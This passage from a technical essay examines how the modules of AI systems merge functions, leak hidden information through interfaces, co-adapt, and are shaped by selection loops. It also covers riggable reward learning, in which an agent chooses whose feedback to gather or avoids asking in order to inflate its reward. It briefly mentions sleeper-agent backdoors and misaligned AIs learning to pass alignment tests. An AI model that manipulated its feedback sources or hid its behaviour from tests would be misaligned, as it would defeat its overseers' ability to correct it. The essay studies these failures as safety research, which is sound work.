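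All of this happens because the planner's loss is the evaluator's own score. If developers instead train the three modules on riders' actual approval, inflating the score doesn't by itself reduce the loss. The gradient pushes the evaluator towards whatever scores lead the planner to timetables that riders like. Those scores might be accurate, or they might also encode other information that helps the planner. Most of the experimental evidence concerns this kind of shared loss, where the final output has a correct answer that the modules can't alter.

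### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two modules joined by an interface that people can read. The concept module takes an image and scores a list of concepts chosen by people, such as whether a knee x-ray shows bone spurs. The label module receives only those scores and predicts a label, such as how severe the arthritis is. The training data contain correct answers for both the concepts and the label, so researchers can check each module separately.

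*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways to train the pair:

- In independent training, each module learns from correct answers, so the label module practises on true concepts.
- In sequential training, the concept module learns first and then stays fixed, while the label module learns from its predictions.
- In joint training, both modules learn at once on the label loss plus $\beta$ times the concept loss.

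One dataset had 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The other had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The knee errors below are root-mean-square errors, and the bird errors are the share of wrong answers.

| Training | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
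| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| One network, no concepts | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

Joint training cut errors in identifying bird species by about a sixth and hardly changed errors in predicting concepts. Judging by its accuracy on new data, the concept module was still predicting concepts.

As a stricter check, Koh and colleagues also replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. This should lower the error if the label module uses each score only for its stated meaning, and it usually did. For example, correcting just two concepts lowered the error on knee grades from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with $\beta=0.01$, inserting the true concepts slightly raised the error. The label module had apparently learned to rely on something in the predicted scores that the true ones lacked.

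Some of the difference between training methods comes from the inputs used to train the label module. Independent training uses true concepts, whereas sequential and joint training use only predicted ones, which leaves the label module unfamiliar with true values. A weak response to corrections therefore doesn't prove that the concept module has changed.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two joint models on synthetic images of coloured shapes, one with $\beta=0.1$ and the other with $\beta=0.01$. Both had an accuracy of 1.000 on the concepts and on the label, so measuring each module's accuracy on fresh data, the natural check for whether functions have merged, would have shown no fault in either model. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, the model with $\beta=0.1$ did as well as a label module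 trained on true concepts, but the model with $\beta=0.01$ scored 67 percentage points lower than that module.

Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of how such a model could mislead people. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, and one of its concepts is how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. Joint training can encode signs of spread in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who then corrects that score also changes the hidden signal, and the recommendation may shift for reasons unrelated to the correction.

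Raising $\beta$ reduces the extra information in the concept models' scores, as the evaluator calculation suggests it should. But the calculation has the error shrinking towards zero as $\beta$ grows, while the extra information levelled off above zero. When $\beta$ went above about 10, the models concentrated so heavily on concepts that they sometimes failed to learn the label.

### Leakage without a shared gradient

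Leakage means that an interface carries information beyond its intended content and that other modules use it. Joint training rewards the concept module for encoding other useful signals in its scores. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage also happens without a shared loss.

The synthetic data had two input features, three mutually exclusive concepts and a yes-or-no label. A network that saw only the true concepts predicted the label correctly 74.5% of the time. A separately trained concept module identified the right concept 87.0% of the time. A label module trained afterwards on that module's output was right 95.9% of the time, so the imperfect concept predictions were far more useful for predicting the label than the true concepts were.

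This happens because the concept module passes on numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Each number roughly reflects how far the input lies from the boundary between having the concept and not having it. Three of these numbers are enough to locate the input approximately in the original data, and the label module can learn the label from that position. A network given the original features was right 99.3% of the time, so the bottleneck had removed very little information about the label. When Mahinpei and colleagues squeezed the numbers into the range from 0 to 1, the label module's accuracy fell to 89.5%, still well above what was possible with the true concepts.

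In an experiment with handwritten digits, the concepts were "is this a four?" and "is this a five?", but the data contained no fours or fives, so the correct answer was always no. The label module still classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The modules in both experiments were trained sequentially, so no gradient from the label loss reached the concept module, and adding a stop-gradient between the two would have made no difference. The label module learned to exploit the existing interface. The concept module's function stayed the same, but the label module also came to do some of the interpretation of the raw input.

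A shared gradient can make leakage worse, particularly if the concepts omit something the label depends on. In another test from Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was "yes" when at least two of three independent yes-or-no facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Knowing those two perfectly allows 75% accuracy, because the label is certain when they agree and equally likely to be "yes" or "no" when they don't. Jointly trained models exceeded 90% when the concept loss had a low weight. In those models, each concept score also partly indicated the missing fact, even though that fact was independent of both concepts.

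These experiments are small and old, but later work has mostly confirmed them. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated a close variant of the digit experiment and got 67.3% accuracy. When they rounded every concept score to yes or no, accuracy dropped to 50.5%. Rounding has a drawback, since it removes the concept module's uncertainty from the label module's input. It also works less well with many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that 100 meaningless yes-or-no concepts were enough to tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time.

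Newer designs haven't removed the problem. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which includes tests that retrain on shuffled concept labels, found strong leakage in a model whose label module takes continuous concept scores as input. A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no measured leakage scored that low because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

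### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers have been wrong to treat leakage as a defect to always eliminate. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. A model that uses only the listed concepts must therefore be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it supplies what the concepts lack while keeping each concept in a known place, so that a person can correct one concept without disturbing the rest.

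The main demonstration uses the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model passes its 22 concept scores to the label module along with 500 unlabelled numbers. It is trained with an extra loss that measures label errors when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. This model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without leakage. It predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model and still improved when given corrections.

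Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the label modules in the leaky and independent models used the concepts similarly. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 matched, close to the 4.5 that matched between two independent models with different random starts. Without the extra loss, only 2.0 matched. This is decent evidence that a developer can add a leaky channel without causing the label module to stop using the named concepts.

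Espinosa Zarlenga concedes, though, that some leaky models almost entirely stop responding to corrections when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga also considers it legitimate to worry that leakage can encourage shortcuts and make corrections fail when the data change, but argues that shortcuts are a general weakness of neural networks.

A gain of 26 percentage points in identifying birds is probably worth adding 500 unreadable numbers. Such numbers look harder to justify in an agent whose safety depends on people inspecting what passes between modules. If the bus predictor sent 500 unlabelled numbers along with its forecast of waiting times, an inspector could read the forecast and still not know why the planner chose a timetable.

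### Modules that take over each other's work

The concept module in a bottleneck has a loss for its own task, but the modules in a neural module network often have only the loss on the final answer. These networks answer a question by assembling small modules into a program. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black" against two photographs, a module called "find" should mark every dog, and "filter" should keep the black ones. Then "count" should count all the dogs and the black dogs separately, and a last step compares the totals.

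*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the modules do what their names suggest. Experts marked the correct output of each module in 536 examples from NLVR2, a dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs. The researchers scored the modules from 0 to 1 on how well their outputs matched the experts' markings. The best possible score was 0.89 because the network could only select from boxes proposed by an object detector.

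The network with the most flexible counting module answered 71.2% of questions correctly, but its modules scored 0.11. For the sentence about dogs, a basic network correctly answered "false" even though "find" had missed one of the dogs. The network had combined finding and filtering into one step. In another example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet "count" still gave the correct total of three. This counting module could do some of the finding itself because it had access to each box's visual features.

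Subramanian and colleagues tried several repairs. They replaced the counting module with a simpler one that had fewer than 300 parameters and no access to visual features. They pretrained "find" and "filter" on another dataset labelled with correct boxes. They also hid the rest of the sentence from each module. Before that change, a module meant to find llamas found none, presumably because its representation of the word "llamas" also included information from the nearby word "eating", and no llama in the picture was eating.

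| Version | Correct answers | Module score |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Simple counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Simple counting module, pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Simple counting module, pretraining, hidden words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Together, the repairs brought the modules to about half of the best possible score but lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The pretraining result is the most relevant to whether separation lasts, because the modules got no further supervision for their own jobs once training on final answers began. Some of the benefit survived that later training, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of their pretrained skill the modules lost.

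Extra supervision did not lower the answer score on DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages. To find the longest touchdown in a match report, "find" should select all the touchdowns and another module should pick the longest. When only the overall program and the final answer were supervised, the modules had an error score of 11.2 (lower is better). Adding approximate supervision for intermediate outputs reduced this to 6.5, and the score for final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Without the modules for sorting and comparing, "find" had to do part of their work, and the error was 8.4.

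Letting the network bypass some of its modules had a similar effect. One version included a module that could read the passage and answer directly. Without this module, the error of the other modules fell from 9.5 to 6.9, but the score for final answers also fell, from 63.5 to 60.8.

The evidence is mixed on whether modules that do their own jobs also cope better with new questions, which would be convenient for safety. In one DROP experiment, the network was trained on questions about maximums and then tested on questions about minimums. Supervising the modules raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. On NLVR2, by contrast, the network whose modules did their jobs worst tended to generalise best.

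*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, describes another module network whose modules mostly performed their intended functions, although one became a preprocessing step. All of these networks are tiny by current standards, but the concern still applies. Robotics researchers have more recently seen gradients from a new action module damage the pretrained model it was attached to.

### Two translators trained further together

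Most of these experiments train modules together from the start, or nearly so. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) started with two separately trained translation modules, one from French to English and the other from English to German. They then fine-tuned the pair to translate French image captions into German through English. The French-to-English module's only reward was the probability that the other module assigned to the correct German sentence.

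BLEU measures translation quality by how closely a translation matches a reference, and higher is better. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the score for the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the English began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table". The German module still produced a sensible sentence about an older man in a black shirt, even though the English had left out the word "man".

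Some English words also acquired private meanings. In one model, "punk" came to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 examples where the reference had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. This weakens the argument that people can oversee a modular agent by reading what its modules write to each other. The messages still consisted of English words, but an inspector who read them in their ordinary sense would have misunderstood the French-to-English module.

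Much of the improvement in German didn't depend on changing the French-to-English module. When Lee and colleagues froze that module and trained only the other one, the German score reached 22.37, about three quarters of the gain from joint fine-tuning. They also tried rewarding the French-to-English module for fluent English that matched the picture, which kept it closer to its own job and helped the whole system. With a language model trained on image captions, the English score recovered to 26.24 and the German score rose to 27.86, higher than with the shared reward alone.

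That result may not carry over to every task, because good English is already an efficient way to pass a caption to a module that learned from good English. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) later presented another way to limit the drift. The method repeatedly copies an agent, fine-tunes the copy on the task, and then trains the original to imitate the copy. This reduced drift and improved task performance in both a toy game and a translation game.

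### Which kind of merging occurred

The experiments differ in whether the modules' objectives merged and in which module's function changed.

| Experiment | Objectives | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint concept models (Koh and colleagues; Parisini and colleagues) | Merged by design | With a weak concept loss, concept scores also served the label |
| Sequential concept models (Mahinpei and colleagues) | Separate | The label module did some of the work of reading the input |
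| Module networks (Subramanian and colleagues) | Merged by design | Modules absorbed or skipped each other's steps |
| Translators (Lee and colleagues) | Merged during fine-tuning | One module largely stopped producing usable English |

None of these results shows decisions merging. The concept models classify images, the module networks answer questions, and the translators translate. The researchers didn't test whether a single goal would predict how these systems adapt to a change.

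Merged functions might even make a system worse at pursuing the goal its developers intended. In the bus example, once the evaluator has inflated the score for cancelled routes, the planner gets better at raising the score and worse at running a service riders approve of.

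## How modules adapt to each other without a shared loss

Without a shared loss, no gradient from the planner's loss reaches the evaluator, so the planner's loss can't directly inflate the evaluator's scores. But modules can still adapt to each other. Developers may choose among trained versions of a module based on how well the whole system performs. A module may learn from another module's outputs, including its mistakes. One module's actions may also determine what data another module learns from.

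### Selection by an outer loop

An outer loop is a slower process that selects among trained systems or settings by overall performance. A well-known example comes from Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Their method trains many networks side by side, each with its own parameters and its own hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which gradient descent doesn't change). It repeats four operations:

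1. Each network takes a number of gradient steps on its training loss.
2. The program measures how well each network performs.
3. A network that performs badly replaces its parameters and hyperparameters with copies of a better network's.
4. The program randomly alters the copied hyperparameters, and training resumes.

The performance measure can differ from the training loss, and it doesn't need a gradient. In a toy problem from the paper, the aim is to maximise $Q=1.2-(\theta_0^2+\theta_1^2)$, but the networks can only follow the gradient of $\hat Q=1.2-(h_0\theta_0^2+h_1\theta_1^2)$, where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are hyperparameters. Both networks start at $(0.9, 0.9)$. With $h=(1,0)$, a network drives $\theta_0$ to zero and leaves $\theta_1$ unchanged, so $Q$ stops at about 0.4. With $h=(0,1)$, it drives $\theta_1$ to zero instead, and $Q$ stops at the same value. If a network inherits parameters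 from one of these runs and continues with a different $h$, it can shrink both parameters and raise $Q$ above 0.4 without using the gradient of $Q$.

In a modular agent, $\hat Q$ would correspond to a module's own loss and $Q$ to the performance of the whole system.

### An incentive that selection uncovered

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such a loop changes what a learner does when its own loss or reward stays the same. They studied learners that can do better by changing their future inputs. For example, a news recommender can drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A learner trained only on its current loss shouldn't normally discover this strategy.

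One test was based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agent played against its own previous move, for these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. The agent was trained only on its current reward, so it should have learned to defect, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per round and constant cooperation earns 0.

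Without an outer loop, the agents almost always learned to defect. With population-based training, they often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals between selections. Selection used the reward from the last step of each interval, and cooperators did well on that step partly because they had usually cooperated on the step before.

This happened even when the program selected among agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues describe five cooperating agents, one of which starts to defect. It earns 0.5, so the program copies it over a second agent. In the next round the second agent earns 0.5 and the first earns −0.5, so the program copies the second over the first. This only replaces one defector with another, and the other three agents still cooperate.

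The other test was to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best guess for both was zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other at the next step. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the squared error at that step but made later predictions easier. Ordinary gradient descent did not lead to such guesses, whereas training with large populations often did.

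Training can also uncover such an incentive without an outer loop. A Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. This required a specially chosen starting point, without which the agent always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the learner that cooperated gains no advantage when the program selects. With context swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without an outer loop, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

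The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation. A small network recommended articles to ten types of user and trained only to predict their clicks. Showing an article increased a user type's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers ran 20 recommenders at a time and selected on accuracy every ten steps, copying parameters without changing hyperparameters. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and increased the total change in interests. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, selection was associated with more change above 60% accuracy and less below it.

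Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. The copies of the environment drifted apart, so a learner moved to a new copy met users its predictions no longer suited. All of these are toy environments built so that a learner could do better by changing its inputs, and each had a single learner instead of several modules. They are good evidence that selection can act on an incentive even when the inner training does not, but weak evidence about how often real systems contain such an incentive.

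### Keeping the evaluator that works best

Developers can create an outer loop without calling it one. Suppose they train ten evaluators for the bus agent on the same human ratings, try each with the planner, and keep the one that gives the whole system the best score. Each evaluator learned only from its own loss, but the selection favours both accurate evaluators and those whose errors happen to suit this planner.

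Let the system's score with a given evaluator be $X+Z$, where $X$ comes from accuracy and $Z$ from errors that happen to raise the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, the gain from selection splits between them in proportion to their variances. With standard deviations of 0.4 for $X$ and 0.3 for $Z$, 36% of the gain comes from errors.

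There is also a limit on the total gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much a system can gain by choosing among responses with normally distributed rewards. Their argument applies equally to choosing among evaluators. Let $K$ be the divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the distribution of candidates, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scores. For every positive number $t$,

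$$\text{gain}\le \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For picking the best of $n$ candidates, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound on the divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$. In the bus example, $\sigma$ is 0.5:

| Evaluators tried | Upper limit on gain | Average gain | Part due to errors |
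|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 1.72 | 1.62 | 0.58 |

A single round of selection is therefore much weaker than a direct gradient. Selection can only choose among evaluators that separate training has already produced, while a gradient can create errors that separate training almost never would. In the earlier calculation, the planner's loss with a weight of 5 raised the evaluator's score by 5 points. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the developers would need to try around $10^{60}$ evaluators to find an error that large.

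Repeated selection differs because each round can start from the last round's winner. If fresh variation appears every time, the shifts add up, and about 18 rounds of best-of-ten could produce the same 5 points. Training on its own loss would pull the evaluator back between rounds, which is probably one reason short intervals led to more failures in the prisoner's dilemma test. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar contrast in language models, where divergence grew roughly with $\log n$ under best-of-$n$ selection but with the square of the number of steps under reinforcement learning. They caution against comparing the two methods by divergence, since reinforcement learning diverges far more for the same improvement.

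Loops of this kind are already common. The *Optimas* method of Wu and colleagues, for example, accepts a change to one component only if the whole system's score rises. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) compares an AI agent that designed algorithms by forming and testing hypotheses with plain repeated sampling from the same model. Seven of ten versions of the agent failed to beat the sampling, so much of the progress in this sort of automated research seems to come from selection.

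Selection can also raise a measured score without improving what developers care about. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated loop for post-training a 30-billion-parameter model. The loop raised its internal metric to record highs while performance on the external target stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

People disagree about whether selecting on a measure is safer than training on it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, gives an example in which 10% of training ideas produce an aligned AI, and 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. If developers discard each AI that fails and try another idea until one passes, that AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they train on the test and it is easy to circumvent, the chance probably stays near 10%, because misaligned AIs learn to pass.

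The 50% figure is calculated, but the 10% figure is a guess about gradient descent. One commenter objected that the ideas might nearly all work or nearly all fail together. The essay also concedes that aligned AIs may be much rarer and tests much less reliable. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned AIs are twice as likely to pass, discarding the AIs that fail gives about a 2% chance of an aligned one. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, rejects a sharp division between the two uses, since ordinary training losses already contain many measures correlated with alignment. For the bus agent, the essay's reasoning favours choosing evaluators by their accuracy on fresh human ratings. Choosing them by the whole system's score would apply the same mild pressure in favour of evaluators whose errors raise that score.

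### Modules that depend on each other's mistakes

Ordinary separate training can make modules depend on each other's quirks, including their errors, which is called co-adaptation. For example, the label modules learned to exploit leaky concept scores, and the planner allowed ten extra minutes for a bridge because the predictor underestimated delays there.

Let $f$ be the forecast delay, $d$ the real delay and $c$ the planner's allowance. If the planner's loss is $\tfrac12(f+c-d)^2$, training brings $c$ to $d-f$, which is ten minutes. If a developer then fixes the predictor so that $f=d$, the planner still adds ten minutes, and its loss rises from 0 to 50. Retraining the planner would bring $c$ to zero, but a developer who tests the new predictor before retraining the planner will see the system perform worse, and may reject the predictor even though it is more accurate.

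The gradient of the planner's own loss pushes the planner to adapt here, but that gradient does not update the predictor. Selection can keep the predictor wrong if developers or an automatic rule reject any change that lowers the system's score, even one that corrects the predictor's errors.

Retraining doesn't always solve the problem. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studied a driving system in which one network estimates depth from a pair of cameras and others use its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. No gradient passes from the detectors to the depth network. A new depth network cut the estimation error from 1.28 to 1.21, but one car detector's precision fell from 39.9 to 38.8 even after it was retrained on the new estimates.

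The likely cause was that the new depth network was better at nearby objects but worse at distant ones, and most cars were far away. One of the pedestrian detectors also got worse, from 34.4 to 27.6, apparently because noisy images of distant pedestrians disrupted its training. When the researchers trained it only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the better depth network raised its precision from 30.5 to 34.2. Co-adaptation is therefore only one possible explanation when improving one module hurts the whole system.

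### Language-model pipelines and the "Linguistic Contract"

In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) make a stronger claim about co-adaptation. They built a customer-service agent for a shop from four modules. The first rewrites the customer's request, the second plans, the third (the router) picks a software tool, and the fourth writes the reply. Each module is a call to the same fixed language model with a different prompt. A second model supplied correct outputs for each module, and a third scored how far the agent's outputs fell short of them. The scores for the four modules combine into a failure index, where lower is better.

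To find the weakest module, Yoon and Kim replaced one module's output at a time with the correct one and reran the rest of the agent, on 500 tasks. Correcting the router lowered the failure index most, by 1.018, compared with 0.357 for the rewriter. They then tried to repair each module by adding five of its past mistakes, with corrections, to its prompt. The results below are changes in the failure index on separate tasks, 111 for two of the models and 49 for Qwen3-32b.

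| Model | Examples added to router | Examples added to rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32b | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.013 | −0.402 |

Repairing the router, the module most responsible for failures, made the agent worse with two of the three models. For those two, the difference between repairing the router and repairing the rewriter was statistically significant. The improvement from repairing the rewriter, compared with no repair, was not significant for any model after correction for multiple comparisons. Rewriting the router's instructions or giving it a stronger model made almost no difference.

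Yoon and Kim explain this with what they call the Linguistic Contract, in which later modules adapt to the typical errors of earlier ones, so correcting an earlier module breaks the fit. They support this with a "compensator rate" for the router, which they treat as a sign of co-adaptation. The rate was 98.2% for GPT-4o mini and 96.0% for Qwen3-32b, the two models that the repair harmed, and 0% for Llama 4 Scout.

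The evidence that the repair result comes from later modules adapting to the router's errors is weak. Nothing in the pipeline was trained during the experiment, so later modules could not have learned those errors during it. At most, their prompts happened to suit the errors. Replacing the router's output with the correct one also lowered the failure index by 2.007 for GPT-4o mini and 1.795 for Llama 4 Scout, the best result for each model. If the module that writes replies depended on the router's mistakes, correct routing should have raised the index.

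A simpler explanation is that the added examples made the router worse at choosing tools. After the repair, the share of the agent's first tool choices that were correct fell from 37.8% to 33.3% with GPT-4o mini and from 44.9% to 24.5% with Qwen3-32b. The added examples seem to have caused this drop, perhaps because they consisted of unusually severe mistakes. If so, the agent could have performed worse even if the later modules weren't adapted to anything.

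The compensator rate is also an odd measure of co-adaptation. It counts tasks in which the router, given correct inputs from earlier modules, produces a better final result than its old output would, so it mainly shows that the router makes good use of better inputs. Yoon and Kim's sign of a cleaner output disrupting later modules appeared at the router in only 2 of 500 tasks with GPT-4o mini. They call their support for the hypothesis preliminary. Three models can't establish much of a trend, especially when one was tested with another model's mistakes.

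A better test would be to train the later modules on a faulty router's outputs, correct the router, and then compare those modules with ones trained on a good router from the start.

### Choosing whose opinion counts

Modules can also influence each other through data. Suppose the bus evaluator learns from surveys of two riders, and the planner decides whom to survey. Rider A approves of 90% of timetables and rider B of 30%. If the planner asks A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the evaluator learns an expected approval rate of

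$$0.9p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.6p$$

A planner that chooses at random which of the two to ask gets 60%. If it always asks A, it gets 90% without improving any bus. Every answer is honest, and the evaluator predicts the answers it receives, as intended.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define the property that fails here. Consider an agent that learns its reward function while acting. Let $\pi$ be its policy, $h$ a complete history of its actions and observations, and $e(h)$ the average reward function it would learn from that history. The learning process is *unriggable* if

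$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy, and if this stays true from every point in the history onwards. In the survey, the expected approval rate changes with $p$, so the process is riggable.

Developers can correct the average by multiplying A's answers by $0.5/p$ and B's by $0.5/(1-p)$. The expected result is then $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3$, or 60%, for any $p$ between 0 and 1. At $p=0.9$, each of B's answers gets a weight of 5, which makes the estimate noisy. At $p=1$, the planner never queries B, so no weighting can recover B's answers.

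Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the harm with a simulated child who asks a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right until it asks. It therefore avoids asking and chooses banking, which gives it an apparent reward of 4.9 but a true reward of −0.1. An agent that accepted the answer it knew the parents would give earned 0.9.

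Even an unriggable process can go wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the average is unchanged. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

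This cannot happen under a stronger condition, that the process is *uninfluenceable*. In such a process, facts about the environment fix the reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any process uninfluenceable by using the reward function the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. For the bus agent, the evaluator could learn what an evenly split survey would have found, whatever the planner did. The simplest way to arrange that is to stop the planner from choosing the riders.

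The strength of the pressure depends on what the planner trains on. If each update uses only the current evaluator's score, the planner isn't rewarded for making next month's evaluator give higher scores. It might still favour A by accident, for example if surveys go to riders on the routes that score best. If the planner's reward includes scores from after the evaluator's next update, reinforcement learning will favour asking A, since each percentage point added to $p$ adds 0.6 points to the expected approval rate. This pressure works much like an ordinary reward, but with more delay and noise. An outer loop can create similar pressure even when the planner's own training uses only the current score.

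Choosing between A and B can move the evaluator's estimate only within the range from 30% to 90%, whereas a direct gradient from the planner's loss could push it towards scores that no rider would give. But the distortion is harder to notice, because an evaluator that predicts 90% looks perfectly calibrated on fresh answers from A. On an even sample of both riders, its average squared error is 0.09 higher than that of an evaluator that predicts 60%.

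Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process that lets people modify the reward function while the agent is running will be riggable. That would apply to most agents that keep learning from feedback after release.

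## Training one network on several losses in turn

Most of the modules so far have had their own parameters. Suppose the bus developers instead use one language model that forecasts, scores and plans on request. They train it on forecasting, then on scoring, then on planning, and repeat the cycle. All three losses update the same parameters, so the developers can't freeze the forecaster while the planner trains.

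Language models go through something similar in post-training, the stage after they have learned to predict text. Developers alternate between supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning with several rewards. In this case, the "modules" are skills inside one network.

### What alternating losses produce

A natural guess is that a network trained on several losses in turn ends up minimising their weighted sum. This is roughly right if the steps are small and the losses alternate quickly. One step on $L_1$ followed by one step on $L_2$ changes the parameters by

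$$-\eta\left(\nabla L_1(\theta)+\nabla L_2(\theta)\right)$$

plus an error proportional to $\eta^2$, so the pair of steps nearly equals one step on the sum.

Longer phases behave differently. Let $x$ be the tone of the bus model's answers, from blunt at $-1$ to warm at $1$. Training on riders' questions has the loss $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, and training on engineers' questions has the loss $\tfrac12(x+1)^2$. Their sum is lowest at $x=0$. If each phase lasts $n$ steps of size 0.1, the tone ends up swinging between $a$ and $-a$, where

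$$a=\frac{1-0.9^n}{1+0.9^n}$$

With one step per phase, $a$ is about 0.05, so the model stays close to the compromise. With 50 steps, $a$ is 0.99, and the model almost completely adopts the tone it was last trained on.

*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a 2026 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, rejects both the weighted sum as a general description of such training and the idea that only the latest loss matters. A network that balances several losses does worse in any single phase than one specialised for that phase, so each phase pushes it towards specialising. But if the phases are short, it doesn't have time to specialise fully.

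According to the essay, the result depends mainly on how easily the network can detect which kind of training it is in, and on how much it gains by using the same circuitry (internal computations) for different tasks. There are three possible outcomes:

- **One general mechanism.** If the same computation helps with every task, it survives each change of loss. Arithmetic, for example, helps the bus model both to forecast costs and to plan timetables.
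- **Specialists behind a router.** If the tasks conflict but are easy to tell apart, the network can learn a separate behaviour for each and switch between them. A possible example is a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until its input contains a trigger and then produces harmful output.
- **Repeated overwriting.** If the tasks conflict and the network can't tell them apart, each phase partly erases what the last one taught. The swinging tone is an example.

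A small addition to the tone example shows why the ability to tell tasks apart matters. Let the input contain a cue $c$, which is $k$ for riders and $-k$ for engineers, and let the tone be $x=wc+b$, where training adjusts $w$ and $b$. Both start at zero. The model trains on riders' questions until that loss reaches zero, and then does the same with engineers' questions. Its tone with riders is now

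$$1-\rho-\rho^2,\qquad \rho=\frac{1-k^2}{1+k^2}$$

With a clear cue ($k=1$), this equals 1, so the model is still warm with riders and has also learned to be blunt with engineers. With a faint cue ($k=0.1$), it equals $-0.94$, so the second phase has overwritten nearly everything from the first. Each further switch multiplies the remaining error by $\rho \approx 0.98$, so bringing the error below 0.1 would take roughly 150 more switches.

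A commenter on the essay doubted that a router would form after a single abrupt change from one task to another. During each phase, using that phase's specialist is always best, so training doesn't reward learning when to use each one. The commenter thought that training would need overlapping phases or repeated switches. The calculation supports this when the cue is faint, but one switch was enough when the cue was clear. A reply defending the essay gave the example of training that alternates between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which may be common in AI companies.

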